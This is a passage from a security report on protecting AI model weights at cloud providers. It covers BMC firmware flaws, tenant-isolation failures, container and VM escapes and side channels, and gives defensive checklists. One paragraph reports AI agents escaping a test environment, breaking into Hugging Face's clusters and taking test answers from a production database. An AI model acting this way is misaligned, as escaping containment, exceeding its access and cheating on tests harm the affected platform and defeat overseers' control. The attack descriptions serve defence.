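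Keeping the master key on the tenant's own equipment creates a second record of key requests, which an attacker inside the provider can't edit. The record is more useful for files the tenant rarely reads. Suppose a developer stores a model as 200 files, each with its own data key, and its servers load the model 50 times a day. The equipment would normally receive 10,000 requests a day, and a thief who copied the model once would add only 200, or 2%, which is easy to miss. An archived checkpoint normally generates no requests, so the first one should raise an alarm, and the developer can set the equipment to refuse it. The drawback is that a model in service can't load if the equipment fails.

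Encrypting before upload is the best choice for archives. For copies in use, the strongest option is releasing the key only to hardware that has proved what code it is running.

### The Board's advice on signing keys

After the Storm-0558 breach, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked the major US cloud providers how they protected their identity systems, then recommended the best of their practices to all of them. Each practice was already in use at one or more large providers, so all of them are possible.

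The Board recommended that providers keep signing keys in isolated systems, ideally in hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without releasing it). It accepted that ordinary modules may not be adequate for the largest services. It also recommended that providers replace the keys automatically and often, for example every month, and monitor that this happens.

Replacing keys every month would have made Microsoft's 2016 key useless years before Storm-0558 used it, but it protects model weights less well than email. A spy reading someone's email needs access for weeks, while a thief can copy two terabytes of weights in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, so a stolen key that expires in a day is enough.

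The number of customers a key covers matters more for weights. The Board proposed separate keys for each customer, so that a thief with one key could not reach everybody. Oracle told the Board that each of its customers has its own key pair for signing requests. AWS gives each customer's users their own keys and derives narrower ones from them, so that a signed request can authorise only the action it was made for. Twenty months after the Board finished its review, Wiz found a key in Cosmos DB that covered every account in the service. The Board was writing about identity systems and Cosmos DB is a database, but a reviewer should ask about powerful keys in any system.

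The Board also wanted providers to record each token when they issue it and to reject any token that isn't on record. A forged token would then fail even if its signature were valid, which would have stopped Storm-0558. This might also have stopped Mollema, since Microsoft's services could produce the tokens that impersonated users without involving Entra ID. Google uses this method as far as it can, but the method doesn't work for outside applications that rely on the provider's login.

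Finally, the Board asked providers to log every access to their signing keys and to keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It also asked them to give customers, at no extra charge, a log of all access to their data, including access by the provider's own staff, and to keep that log for at least six months.

### Questions for the provider

The Board wanted CISA to check every year which of these practices each major provider follows and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. A reviewer can put much the same questions to a provider directly and look for answers that include a specific system, number or document. A provider may have good reason to keep some details secret, such as where it stores its keys, but it can answer everything in the table without helping a thief.

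| Question | Answers that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which identity, storage, key-management and control systems does our dedicated cluster share with other customers? | "None, because the machines are yours alone", with no account of how logins and storage work |
| How many customers does each signing key cover, and how old is the oldest one in use? | One key covers every customer, staff replace keys by hand, or nobody knows the age |
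| Do your services check that you issued a token, or only that its signature is valid? | Only the signature, or each product team wrote its own check |
| Which of your internal services can act as one of our users, and where would we see it? | There is no list, or the records are visible only to the provider |
| Does reading one of our encrypted files require separate permission to use the key? | No, from a provider that sells customer-managed keys as protection against its own staff |
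| Who can change the software on our servers and in your storage and key services, where do they work, and who employs them? | "Vetted personnel", with no mention of contractors or countries |
| Who checks the commands that support engineers run, and could that person recognise a harmful one? | The checker confirms the ticket and the clearance but can't read the commands |
| Can we see each time your staff access our data? | Only on a premium plan, only on request, or for less than six months |
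| What did your last outside security review examine, and on which servers? | The design only, or servers without the AI chips we rent |
| Which flaws in the past five years could have let one customer reach another's data? | Only those that required customers to do something |

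## Checking the firmware and management hardware under dedicated clusters

Even on a dedicated cluster, the provider usually controls the firmware, including the software on each server's baseboard management controller (BMC). An intruder who takes over the right component can change the operating system before it starts, and the developer will then load its weights onto a machine the intruder controls.

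### The computers inside and around a server

The table shows the usual arrangement on a dedicated cluster, though contracts differ.

| Component | What it does | Who usually operates it | What an intruder who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Manages the server remotely, even when it is off | Provider | Restart the server, start different software, rewrite other firmware and, on some models, read part of main memory |
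| Boot firmware (UEFI) | Starts the main processor and loads the operating system | Provider, though a tenant with full control can sometimes rewrite it | Alter the operating system as it loads, and so read whatever it can read |
| GPU firmware and GPU board controller | Start and monitor the GPUs | Provider installs it; the tenant can sometimes update it | Possibly change how the GPUs protect their memory |
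| Network processors and adapters | Connect the server to storage and other servers | Provider, at least for processors that separate tenants | Copy traffic, and read or write any memory the server lets them reach |
| Switches | Carry traffic between servers | Provider | Copy traffic between GPUs, which is often unencrypted |
| Fabric manager | Decides which GPUs can exchange data directly | Tenant on many eight-GPU servers; provider on larger shared systems | Connect an outside GPU to the tenant's group |
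| Management network | Connects the BMCs and switches to the provider's staff | Provider | Try to log in to every BMC on it |

The BMC is the most useful of these to a thief. One login to it gives access to the server's keyboard, screen, power switch and boot disk, according to *Lights Out*, a conference talk by the chief executive of the security company runZero (Moore, 2026).

It is less clear how much of a server's memory a BMC can read. Moore found that this depends on the model, although Eclypsium, a firmware security company, has written that BMCs have continual access to memory. HPE's older iLO 4 controller has a 16-megabyte window onto main memory, which researchers used in 2019 to recover encryption keys from a locked machine. On the Supermicro servers Moore studied, an attacker would have to take over the BMC completely and restart the server before trying to read its memory. Even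 then, the server's IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach, could block the attempt.

Restarting a server also clears its GPU memory, so the attacker would have to wait for the weights to load again. Changing the software that the server starts would be simpler. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers found 18 flaws in a widely used BMC firmware, in work that Moore dates to 2023. From the BMC, they got into the server's operating system without a password. They also turned off Secure Boot, which normally stops a server from starting unsigned software.

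The developer could notice the restart, but hardware faults are common in large GPU clusters, so one more restart may not look suspicious unless somebody checks the cause of each one.

An attacker could also steal the weights through the management network. Many BMCs have a one-gigabit network port, which at full speed could transfer the hypothetical two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. A developer that monitors only its servers' main network connections would not see this traffic.

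### Firmware left behind by an earlier customer

In 2018, Eclypsium tested whether one bare-metal customer could leave altered firmware for the next. Its researchers rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, changed one bit in a comment in the BMC firmware, and added an administrator account to the BMC. They returned the server and ordered more from a different account until they got the same machine back, which they recognised by its serial number.

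IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place, along with the BMC's logs and root password. Eclypsium published the results in February 2019 and called the weakness Cloudborne.

The researchers made a harmless change to a server. They chose a data centre with few servers of that type to improve their chances of getting the same one again. A real attacker could not easily choose who received the server next, but could rent and return many servers and wait for a valuable customer. SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reports that IBM issued a firmware update and rated the flaw as low severity. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such flaws, rated it 9.3 out of 10. Its rating is still the better guide for a developer with weights to protect, because the next customer would have had little chance of noticing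 the change.

Cloudborne is in the past, and large developers often get new servers, but developers short of capacity may also rent used ones. In January 2026, Binarly, another firmware security company, warned that malicious firmware could still survive when a server is prepared for a new customer in the usual way, and could expose tenants' models, according to SpaceDaily.

### A flaw that attackers used, and newer findings

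Eclypsium disclosed a more serious flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025. It affected MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could reach the management interface of a vulnerable BMC could take full control without a password.

On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA named no victims, so there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against AI servers. Attackers had used other BMC flaws earlier. Moore mentions ransomware from 2018 and iLOBleed, a malicious program that researchers found in HPE's BMC firmware in 2021.

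SecurityWeek reported that AMI had made patches for the AMI flaw available, but that each server maker then had to pass them on to its own customers. A provider could therefore remain exposed for some time after AMI released the patches, so a tenant should ask when the provider installed the fix on the tenant's own servers.

In August 2026, Moore reported 123 more confirmed flaws across 31 vendors, nine of them critical, from a project that used AI models heavily to analyse firmware. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but four chains of flaws let an attacker become an administrator without one. Moore also found it harder to get from a BMC into the server's own firmware or memory than to take over the BMC itself.

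runZero lists products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell and AMI among those affected, along with OpenBMC, open-source software that hyperscalers also use. In September, runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let an intruder get past the login, in a blog post also titled *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). A hyperscaler that designs its own servers may therefore still share flaws with everyone else.

Nvidia's GPU systems have a second controller, the HGX Management Controller, between the BMC and the GPUs. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that someone with administrator access to the BMC on Hopper systems could also gain administrator access to this controller. That September, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) recorded the same kind of flaw in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. The possible consequences included running code and disclosing information. Neither notice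 says that the controller can read weights in GPU memory, but until the provider installs the fixes, a developer should assume that an intruder in the BMC can also reach the GPU board.

The known flaws in the GPUs' own firmware look less serious. The UAE alert also describes one that a tenant could exploit, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a misconfiguration that could allow unsafe debugging access. The stated consequence of both is that the GPU stops working.

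Network equipment also needs updates, which a developer would miss by asking only about server firmware. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* describes a high-risk flaw in BlueField, Nvidia's network processor, that could let attackers manipulate data, though nobody had reported attacks. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (License System) Products February 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) covers the operating systems on Nvidia's switches.

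### Signed boot and measured boot

With signed boot, each program checks the signature of the next before running it. The first check has to come from a hardware root of trust, which is something an attacker can't rewrite, such as code fixed in a chip. A valid signature shows who issued the firmware but not whether it has flaws, so a server also needs to reject old versions with known vulnerabilities.

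Recent flaws in Supermicro's products show several ways that firmware signature checks can fail. In January 2025 the company patched a flaw in the check that its BMCs make before accepting new firmware. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that Binarly had bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw on a board sold with a root of trust. That board's root of trust checked only the first program the BMC ran, so modified versions of the BMC's main operating software could still start. The board also accepted older firmware.

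In January 2026 Supermicro issued fixes for two more flaws, which Binarly also describes as bypassing the protections. Another BMC flaw followed in June, found by employees of CoreWeave, a neocloud. Exploiting it required administrator access but could permanently compromise the controller. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of any of the 2026 flaws. It is encouraging that a neocloud attacks its own hardware to look for weaknesses, and a tenant can reasonably ask other providers whether they do the same.

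Measured boot records what ran, whether or not it had a valid signature. Before each program starts, the one before it calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes. It sends the hash to a security chip called a TPM, which combines it with the value already in a register:

new value = hash(old value followed by the program's hash)

Until the server restarts, software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a modified program can't erase the record of itself. To check a server, the developer sends it a fresh random number, and the TPM signs that number together with the register values. The developer then compares the values with those expected for approved firmware.

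TPM measurements are strong evidence of how a server started only if several conditions hold. The code that takes the first measurement must be genuine, which again requires a root of trust. The developer needs the manufacturer's correct values for comparison, and these change with every update. The developer also has to know which TPM belongs to which server, or a compromised server could pass the check with a healthy server's measurements. On a virtual machine, the provider's software usually emulates the TPM, so the measurements are little use against an attacker who controls that software.

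Even a perfect attestation result usually covers only the main processor's software at startup. The BMC, network processors and GPU board need separate measurements, and confidential GPUs can sign a similar statement about their firmware. An attacker who breaks into the BMC after the server has started may leave the startup measurements unchanged.

Attackers still target boot firmware. In late October, Harper (2026) reported in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* that an exploit aimed at servers and data centres was circulating.

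### Rewriting firmware between tenants

Cloud providers can address Cloudborne directly by re-flashing, or rewriting, the firmware on a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) before giving the server to a new customer. Reinstalling the operating system leaves this firmware unchanged because the BMC stores it in separate memory.

A compromised BMC may also fake the update. The iLOBleed malware faked firmware updates and remained installed, so the version number a BMC reports is poor evidence that an update worked. The provider should write the firmware by a route the BMC doesn't control, such as a separate security chip or a device attached to the memory, then read it back and compare its hash with the manufacturer's.

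Stored settings need checking too. Moore found that on several generations of one vendor's BMC, a malicious settings file could survive a reset without any change to the firmware, so checking only the firmware's hash would miss it. Re-flashing also leaves altered hardware in place and reinstalls any flaws in the official version.

### Separating the management network

A management network should let only a few authorised machines reach the BMCs. Cloudflare says its management networks can be reached only from inside each data centre, through controlled gateway machines. It also limits the requests that programs on a server can send to the BMC and replaces the factory passwords.

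Some providers have fallen well short of this. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet. About two-thirds gave out data that an attacker could use to guess a password offline. Lava tested two BMCs at an American provider of bare-metal GPU servers and recovered both passwords, which matched the manufacturer's factory format. The provider fixed the problem after Lava reported it.

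BMCs taken off the internet are still exposed to anyone already inside the network. In Moore's scans, 19% of the management devices on the public internet gave out such password data, compared with 47% on companies' internal networks. The internal sample wasn't specific to cloud providers, which may do better, but the result suggests that the network boundary alone isn't enough protection.

The boundary may not exist as a network diagram shows it. Moore explains that some servers let the BMC share the main network port and that an administrator can switch a BMC to this mode by command. Many servers also have an internal channel through which anyone with full control of the operating system can manage the BMC without a password. Some bare-metal providers disable this channel because their customers have that control.

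### Inspecting replacement parts

The parts inside a server also exchange management messages, often without verifying each other's identity. Moore warns that a counterfeit part, a second-hand circuit board or a network card with bad firmware could attack the BMC from inside the server.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend inspecting critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before its first use and periodically afterwards. For AI chips, they recommend that developers test a sample on delivery to confirm that memory isolation stops the server from accessing the chip's memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

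Testing a sample is a poor way to find tampering with a few chips, though it works well for design faults that affect every chip. If an attacker had altered 1% of a large delivery, a random sample of 50 parts would include an altered one only about 40% of the time. Few tenants could X-ray every part, so most have to rely heavily on serial numbers, sealed deliveries and signed device identities.

### Checks before a new cluster receives weights

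The developer can scan the network and request TPM values itself, but it needs the provider's cooperation for most of the other checks. It should agree on them before signing the contract and complete them in this order:

1. **List the hardware.** The provider supplies serial numbers and firmware versions for every component in the first table. The developer compares this list with what its own software detects.
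2. **Establish the servers' history.** The evidence is a record of earlier use and a dated re-flashing log for each component, with the method and the hash read back afterwards.
3. **Check for known flaws.** The provider shows when it installed each relevant fix. On a test server, an attempt to install an older, vulnerable version should fail.
4. **Test the management network.** Scans from the developer's servers and from an ordinary customer account should get no answer from any BMC. The provider also supplies its access rules, proof that it has replaced the factory passwords, and the settings for shared ports and internal channels.
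5. **Measure every server.** The developer keeps the TPM's signed answer to a fresh random number, the expected values, and the record linking that TPM to the server's serial number.
6. **Test the alarms.** The provider opens a BMC console session and restarts a server. Both events should appear promptly in logs that the developer holds outside the provider's systems.

The results become the baseline for later comparisons. The developer should keep the weights and their decryption keys off the cluster until the checks are complete.

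### Checks after a repair

A dedicated cluster may keep the same tenant for years, so repairs can create far more opportunities for tampering than handovers do. If technicians repaired 1% of the servers in a cluster of 1,250 each month, the developer would have about 150 repaired servers to check every year. Most of the work therefore has to be automatic:

1. **Withdraw access before the repair.** The developer removes the server's permission to fetch weights or keys. A test request that the storage service refuses is the evidence.
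2. **Match the work to the ticket.** The ticket names the technician and gives the serial numbers of parts removed and installed. These should agree with the data centre's entry log and the hardware list.
3. **Account for removed storage.** A failed disk may hold a copy of the weights. The provider supplies proof of erasure or destruction with the disk's serial number, and the developer may prefer to keep the disk or watch its destruction.
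4. **Rewrite and read back the firmware.** This includes the new part and the BMC, even if the technician replaced only a GPU. The evidence is a new set of hashes.
5. **Compare the server with its baseline.** A fresh TPM answer, the BMC's account list and its settings should show no change that the ticket doesn't explain.
6. **Restore access.** Someone at the developer approves the server's return, and the log records which results that person relied on.

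If a server fails the comparison, the provider should copy its firmware and settings before re-flashing it. Otherwise, the repair could destroy the only evidence of tampering.

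## Testing the separation between tenants

Developers with dedicated clusters don't share servers with other customers, but many developers do. Small companies rent single GPUs or parts of them, managed platforms run many customers' models side by side, and a large developer may run its less demanding programs on shared machines. Anyone with an account and a credit card can rent space on shared servers. An attacker who breaks through the barriers between customers, which the provider builds and maintains, gains much the same access as an intruder inside the provider.

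### What separates one customer from another

The main barriers between tenants on a server are virtual machines and containers. A virtual machine has its own operating system. Containers are lighter because they share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts containers, can therefore expose all of them. Many providers run containers inside virtual machines to get both barriers.

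| Barrier | How it separates customers | What a failure can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor limits each customer to its own memory and devices | Everything on the server, including weights on their way to the GPUs |
| Container | The shared kernel limits which files and programs each customer can see | Other customers' files and memory, and often passwords that open further servers |
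| GPU partitioning | The GPU gives each customer a slice of its memory and processors, or customers take turns | Data in a neighbour's slice, or data the previous user left behind |
| Storage permissions | The storage service checks who may open each file or volume | Whole checkpoints, at full download speed |
| Network partitions | Switches carry traffic only between one customer's machines | The names of other customers' machines, and a way to attack them |

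Other customers on the same server are less of a threat to a frontier model than to a small one. The hypothetical two-terabyte model uses every GPU in two eight-GPU servers, leaving none for anyone else. But its developer may still share storage and networks with other customers, and may keep the credentials for the weights on a small virtual machine that shares a server with many of them.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 clouds

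SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI clouds, ran an unusually broad test of these barriers between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the testing, which covered 32 clusters at 25 providers. The testers checked for mistakes in the settings and for published flaws, some more than three years old, that the provider hadn't fixed. They didn't look for new flaws.

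At one provider, the testers ran code on another customer's machines. The provider had put several customers on the same servers and separated them only within Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a cluster. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date, the rules that should have blocked traffic between customers didn't work properly, and the program that manages containers on each server was reachable from the public internet. The testers saw three possible ways to get from one customer's account into another's. With help from AI models, they built an attack for one of these in an afternoon and demonstrated it against a second account the provider had set up for them.

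An attacker who did this to another tenant could probably have read any weights on that tenant's machines. One of the neighbouring tenants was a prominent company that sells access to open models. The weights of those models are public, but an attacker could have read the prompts sent by the company's users and perhaps changed the answers they received.

The provider had used vCluster, a product that divides a Kubernetes cluster among customers. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), the company that makes vCluster blames the provider for ignoring the product's documentation. The company has an interest in blaming the provider, but SemiAnalysis reached the same conclusion.

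A second provider's monitoring dashboard was meant to show each customer only its own machines, but the access key behind it could read every customer's records. The testers could see GPU usage, project names, and how many requests some models were handling. The customers included banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and the country's national intelligence agency. As far as the published list shows, the records contained no weights, but they would have helped a thief choose a target.

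Two other clusters had badly configured InfiniBand, a type of network that connects GPU servers and uses partition keys to control which machines can see each other. In one cluster, the provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default one active, so the testers could list 532 machine names and endpoints, some of which belonged to other customers. They stopped there and told the provider to fix it. In the other, the testers could see 80 machines but couldn't get their own four to communicate. That provider also had a single key that gave full control of every server in the cluster, which an intruder could have stolen and used.

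The fixes took from days to months. SemiAnalysis set a 90-day deadline, and by its account no provider missed it. In the case that exposed the intelligence agency's data, the provider applied a patch within a week. The provider with the shared Kubernetes servers needed repeated reminders over a few months. SemiAnalysis checked some fixes itself and accepted written confirmation of others. When providers were slow or hostile, it sometimes warned their customers and investors.

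These cases show that serious failures exist, but they don't give a failure rate. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) counts 323 providers in the market, so the 25 were about 8% of it. Those providers had supplied the clusters for a published rating, which gave them a reason to prepare the machines carefully. But one of the providers with InfiniBand problems said it had skipped a setting in its rush to hand over the test cluster. The firm sells research on these companies, and the report's headline is harsher than the evidence requires. Still, the individual findings are detailed enough for a provider to check, and they are mostly ordinary mistakes.

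### Container escapes on GPU servers

A container needs extra software to use an Nvidia GPU. Most providers use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs partly outside the container with full control of the server. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore let a customer's program escape its container.

Wiz reported such a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit in September 2024. The toolkit checked which files it was about to connect to a container, but a malicious container could change them between the check and the connection, and so gain access to the server's own files. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists every version up to 1.16.1 as affected. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that the first patch didn't fully fix the flaw.

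Wiz's researchers tried the flaw at two companies that run customers' models. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a conference talk, describe what they found after escaping:

- At Replicate, they found the password to a central queue that carried prompts and outputs for both public and private models.
- At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 servers, which gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models.

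The DigitalOcean result is especially relevant to weight theft because the escape gave access to only one server, but credentials stored there gave access to the rest. Wiz reported the problems to both companies and helped fix them. It withheld the technical details for an extended period so that Nvidia and cloud providers could install the fix.

Wiz (2024) noted that the flaw also affected Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The danger to other customers was smaller there, because a customer's containers normally run on that customer's own virtual machines. An attacker who escaped a container would reach the same customer's other containers but would need a second flaw to reach another customer's.

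In July 2025 Nvidia disclosed another escape, CVE-2025-23266, in all toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. A helper program with full control of the server accepted settings from the customer's container, so a malicious container could make the helper run the attacker's code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and warns that a customer could steal the models of everyone else on the same hardware. Wiz had reported the flaw to Nvidia in May, and Nvidia released a fix two days before Wiz published its account.

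At least nine months later, SemiAnalysis could still exploit the flaw at several of the clouds it tested. The escape gave full control of the virtual machine around the container, and the testers did not try to go further. That control alone lets an attacker reach other customers' containers if they run on the same virtual machine, but not if each customer has a separate one.

An actual intrusion in July 2026 took a similar course. The OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment also attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents first ran code on machines that process uploaded datasets, and within about two days had administrator rights over several Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face had no rule on those clusters to reject containers that requested special privileges or access to the server's files. The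 agents were looking for the answers to a security test, and took them from a production database. The same administrator rights might have helped someone looking for private models.

### Leaks between virtual machines

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container, but two virtual machines on one server still share hardware. An attacker can use a side channel to work out secret data from traces left in that hardware, such as differences in how long an operation takes.

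In January 2018 researchers discovered L1 Terminal Fault, or L1TF, a flaw in many Intel processors. Each processor core keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the L1 cache. L1TF lets a program in a virtual machine read data in that cache even if the data belongs to someone else. Replacing every affected chip would have been expensive, so providers instead clear the cache at certain moments before a customer's program resumes, and they don't let two customers use the same core at once.

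Both measures leave a gap, because the hypervisor still has to use the core while it serves a customer. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, exploits this gap with an attack called L1TF Reloaded. Processors save time by starting work that they may later have to discard. The researchers could make the hypervisor load memory of their choice into the cache during such discarded work. They could then use L1TF from another part of the attacking virtual machine to read the data before it left the cache.

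The researchers tested this on ordinary production servers at Google and Amazon, with both companies' permission. They rented whole machines so that they could only affect their own virtual machines. The companies confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software.

On Google's cloud, the attack copied a web server's private key from a neighbouring virtual machine in 25 of 28 attempts. Successful attempts took 14.2 hours on average. Finding the right places in memory took most of that time, and reading the key took about 0.4 hours. The attack also worked in all ten attempts on a machine that the researchers had kept busy. Neither company's monitoring detected anything during several months of experiments.

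On Amazon's cloud, researchers used the attack to read some of the hypervisor's data and detect other virtual machines, but they could not read those machines' contents. Saidi states in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on Nitro was not at risk. The researchers agree about this attack, though they didn't check every place where customer data might remain.

The attack failed at Amazon because Nitro keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's own address space, so the hypervisor had no customer data to load. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* emphasises another defence, that customers never use the same core at the same time, but Google had a similar rule and the attack succeeded there. A developer comparing providers should therefore ask specifically whether customers' memory is kept out of the hypervisor's address space.

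Google paid the researchers a bounty of more than $150,000 and introduced a similar protection on its vulnerable machines. Both companies also installed a Linux patch that removed the code the attack relied on. The researchers' group, VUSec, credits both companies with encouraging the work and thinks clouds with closed security policies may put users at more risk.

A team at ETH Zurich published a second attack, VMScape, in September 2025. It abuses the branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts what a program will do next. On AMD's Zen processors, the predictor doesn't separate the customer's virtual machine from the provider's software, so a customer can influence the predictions made for that software and make it leak data. Some Intel processors are affected too. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the attack read 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 chip, and found and copied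 a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes.

VMScape is narrower than L1TF Reloaded because it reads only the memory of QEMU, a program that helps run virtual machines on many Linux systems, and not the whole server's memory. Linux distributions released patches, and Intel responded in *VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing protections could deal with the problem on its chips. Xen, another hypervisor, is not affected, according to a discussion summarised in Solar Designer's *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (2025).

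### A key takes seconds and a model takes centuries

These leak rates are fast enough to steal an encryption key but far too slow to copy a large model. A common type of key is 32 bytes, while a model with 250 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 500 gigabytes, which is only a quarter of the size of the hypothetical frontier model.

| Method | Rate | 32-byte key | 500 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
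| L1TF Reloaded | About 1 byte a second | 32 seconds | About 16,000 years |
| VMScape | 32 bytes a second | 1 second | About 500 years |
| Ordinary download with a stolen credential | 100 megabytes a second | Immediate | 83 minutes |

The first two rows leave out the time needed to find the data and assume every byte is correct. At Google, only about half the bytes were read correctly at this speed. The researchers could tell when they had a good copy of the web server's key because it consists of two prime numbers, and a misread number is very unlikely to be prime. With repeated readings, the 256 bytes they needed took about 0.4 hours, or nearly six seconds a byte. At that pace, a 32-byte key would take about three minutes. There is no such simple test for weights, and a single pass over 500 gigabytes would leave about 250 billion bytes wrong.

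An attacker could try to shorten the time needed by renting virtual machines beside many copies of the model and reading a different part of it from each copy. At VMScape's rate, 1,000 virtual machines would cut the total from 500 years to six months. This calculation is only theoretical, because the weights of a running model are in GPU memory, which neither attack reads. VMScape also can't read a neighbour's main memory.

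A stolen key or password is more useful. If a virtual machine holds a credential that opens the developer's checkpoint storage, the attacker only needs to steal that credential to download the weights normally. A stolen encryption key alone isn't enough, because the attacker also needs the encrypted file.

Making credentials expire quickly helps less than the 14-hour average suggests, because the attacker spends most of that time finding the right program in the victim's memory. The rest takes minutes, so a token that lasts an hour could still be valid when the attacker finishes reading it. It is safer to keep such credentials off shared machines entirely and to have the storage service refuse them when they come from an unfamiliar network.

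### When a neighbour takes over the whole server

The centuries-long times in the table apply only to side channels. An attacker who escapes from a virtual machine and takes control of the server can copy the data on it at normal speed.

In July 2026 security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape, a flaw that had existed for 16 years in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) quotes Kim's warning that the flaw threatened public clouds, particularly those that let customers run virtual machines inside their own virtual machines. Google paid $250,000 for the discovery, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported on 8 July that a demonstration of the flaw was public but that nobody was known to have used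 it in an attack.

Reports of other flaws followed Januscape. Later that month, the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 espQueueMask Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) described a way to escape virtual machines on VMware's ESXi. In October, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported another Linux flaw.

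Because escapes are this frequent, how quickly a provider installs fixes matters a great deal. Only a handful of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested tracked security notices automatically, and most of the others updated their software monthly or less often. A monthly schedule can leave a server vulnerable for weeks after a working demonstration of an escape becomes public.

### Memory on a shared GPU

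In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The chips didn't clear a small working memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On one AMD card, the researchers collected about 181 megabytes for each question another user asked a seven-billion-weight model, and reconstructed its answers. Nvidia's chips didn't have the flaw. LeftoverLocals is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a leak from a GPU can be millions of times larger than the processor leaks described above.

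Newer work on GPUs has concentrated on Rowhammer, an attack that changes data without permission. Reading one row of memory cells very rapidly can disturb neighboring cells and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. In 2025, a University of Toronto team demonstrated an attack of this kind, GPUHammer, on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card. They changed a single bit in another user's image-recognition model and reduced its accuracy from about 80% to under 1%.

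GPUHammer damages a model but doesn't steal it. In 2026 the Toronto group went further with GPUBreach, which uses the same Rowhammer effect to alter the tables that control which memory each program can access. An attacker can then read other programs' data on the GPU, including, in principle, model weights.

For a frontier developer this is still a distant threat. The attacker has to be using the same GPU as the victim, and these demonstrations used cards with a different type of memory from the data-centre chips that run the largest models. The Toronto team's GPUHammer tests found no changed bits on an A100, an older data-centre chip. Nvidia recommends turning on error correction, which repairs single changed bits but may not repair several at once. A small company that rents part of a workstation card should check that the provider has turned on error correction.

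### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and machines of one's own

Some of these findings depend on the type of provider, and many disappear if the developer has the machine to itself.

| Finding | Hyperscalers | Neoclouds | If nobody shares the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container escapes | Usually end inside the customer's own virtual machine | Reach other customers where containers are the only barrier | No neighbour to attack |
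| L1TF Reloaded | Exposed customers' data at Google before the fix, but not at Amazon | Possible on old Intel chips without the fixes | No neighbour to attack |
| VMScape | Probably a small risk at Amazon and Google, which use their own software in place of QEMU | Possible where the provider uses QEMU and hasn't installed the patches | No neighbour to attack |
| Hypervisor escapes | Possible until the provider installs the fix | Possible, perhaps for longer | No neighbour to attack |
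| GPU memory attacks | Possible only where customers share a GPU | The same | No neighbour, but the provider must clear the memory between customers |
| Faults in shared networks, storage or monitoring | ChaosDB and CosmosEscape were comparable failures | SemiAnalysis found several | The risk remains |

RAND's rule against shared machines at SL3 therefore removes most of the risks in the table. It doesn't address the last row, which includes several of the worst findings from SemiAnalysis's tests, or server firmware altered by an earlier customer. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs rent bare-metal clusters from neoclouds and generally allow the operator only read-only access. This is sensible, but these labs still need to check the network and storage they share with other customers.

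There is less evidence about neoclouds than about hyperscalers. Google's bounties give outsiders a good reason to attack its systems and report what they find, but Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for such reports. A neocloud may therefore have no published flaws because few people have looked for them.

### Tests with and without the provider's consent

A tenant can learn a good deal from inside its own account, without trying to break anything. Provider rules differ, so it should read the terms of service before any network scan. The following checks are usually uncontroversial:

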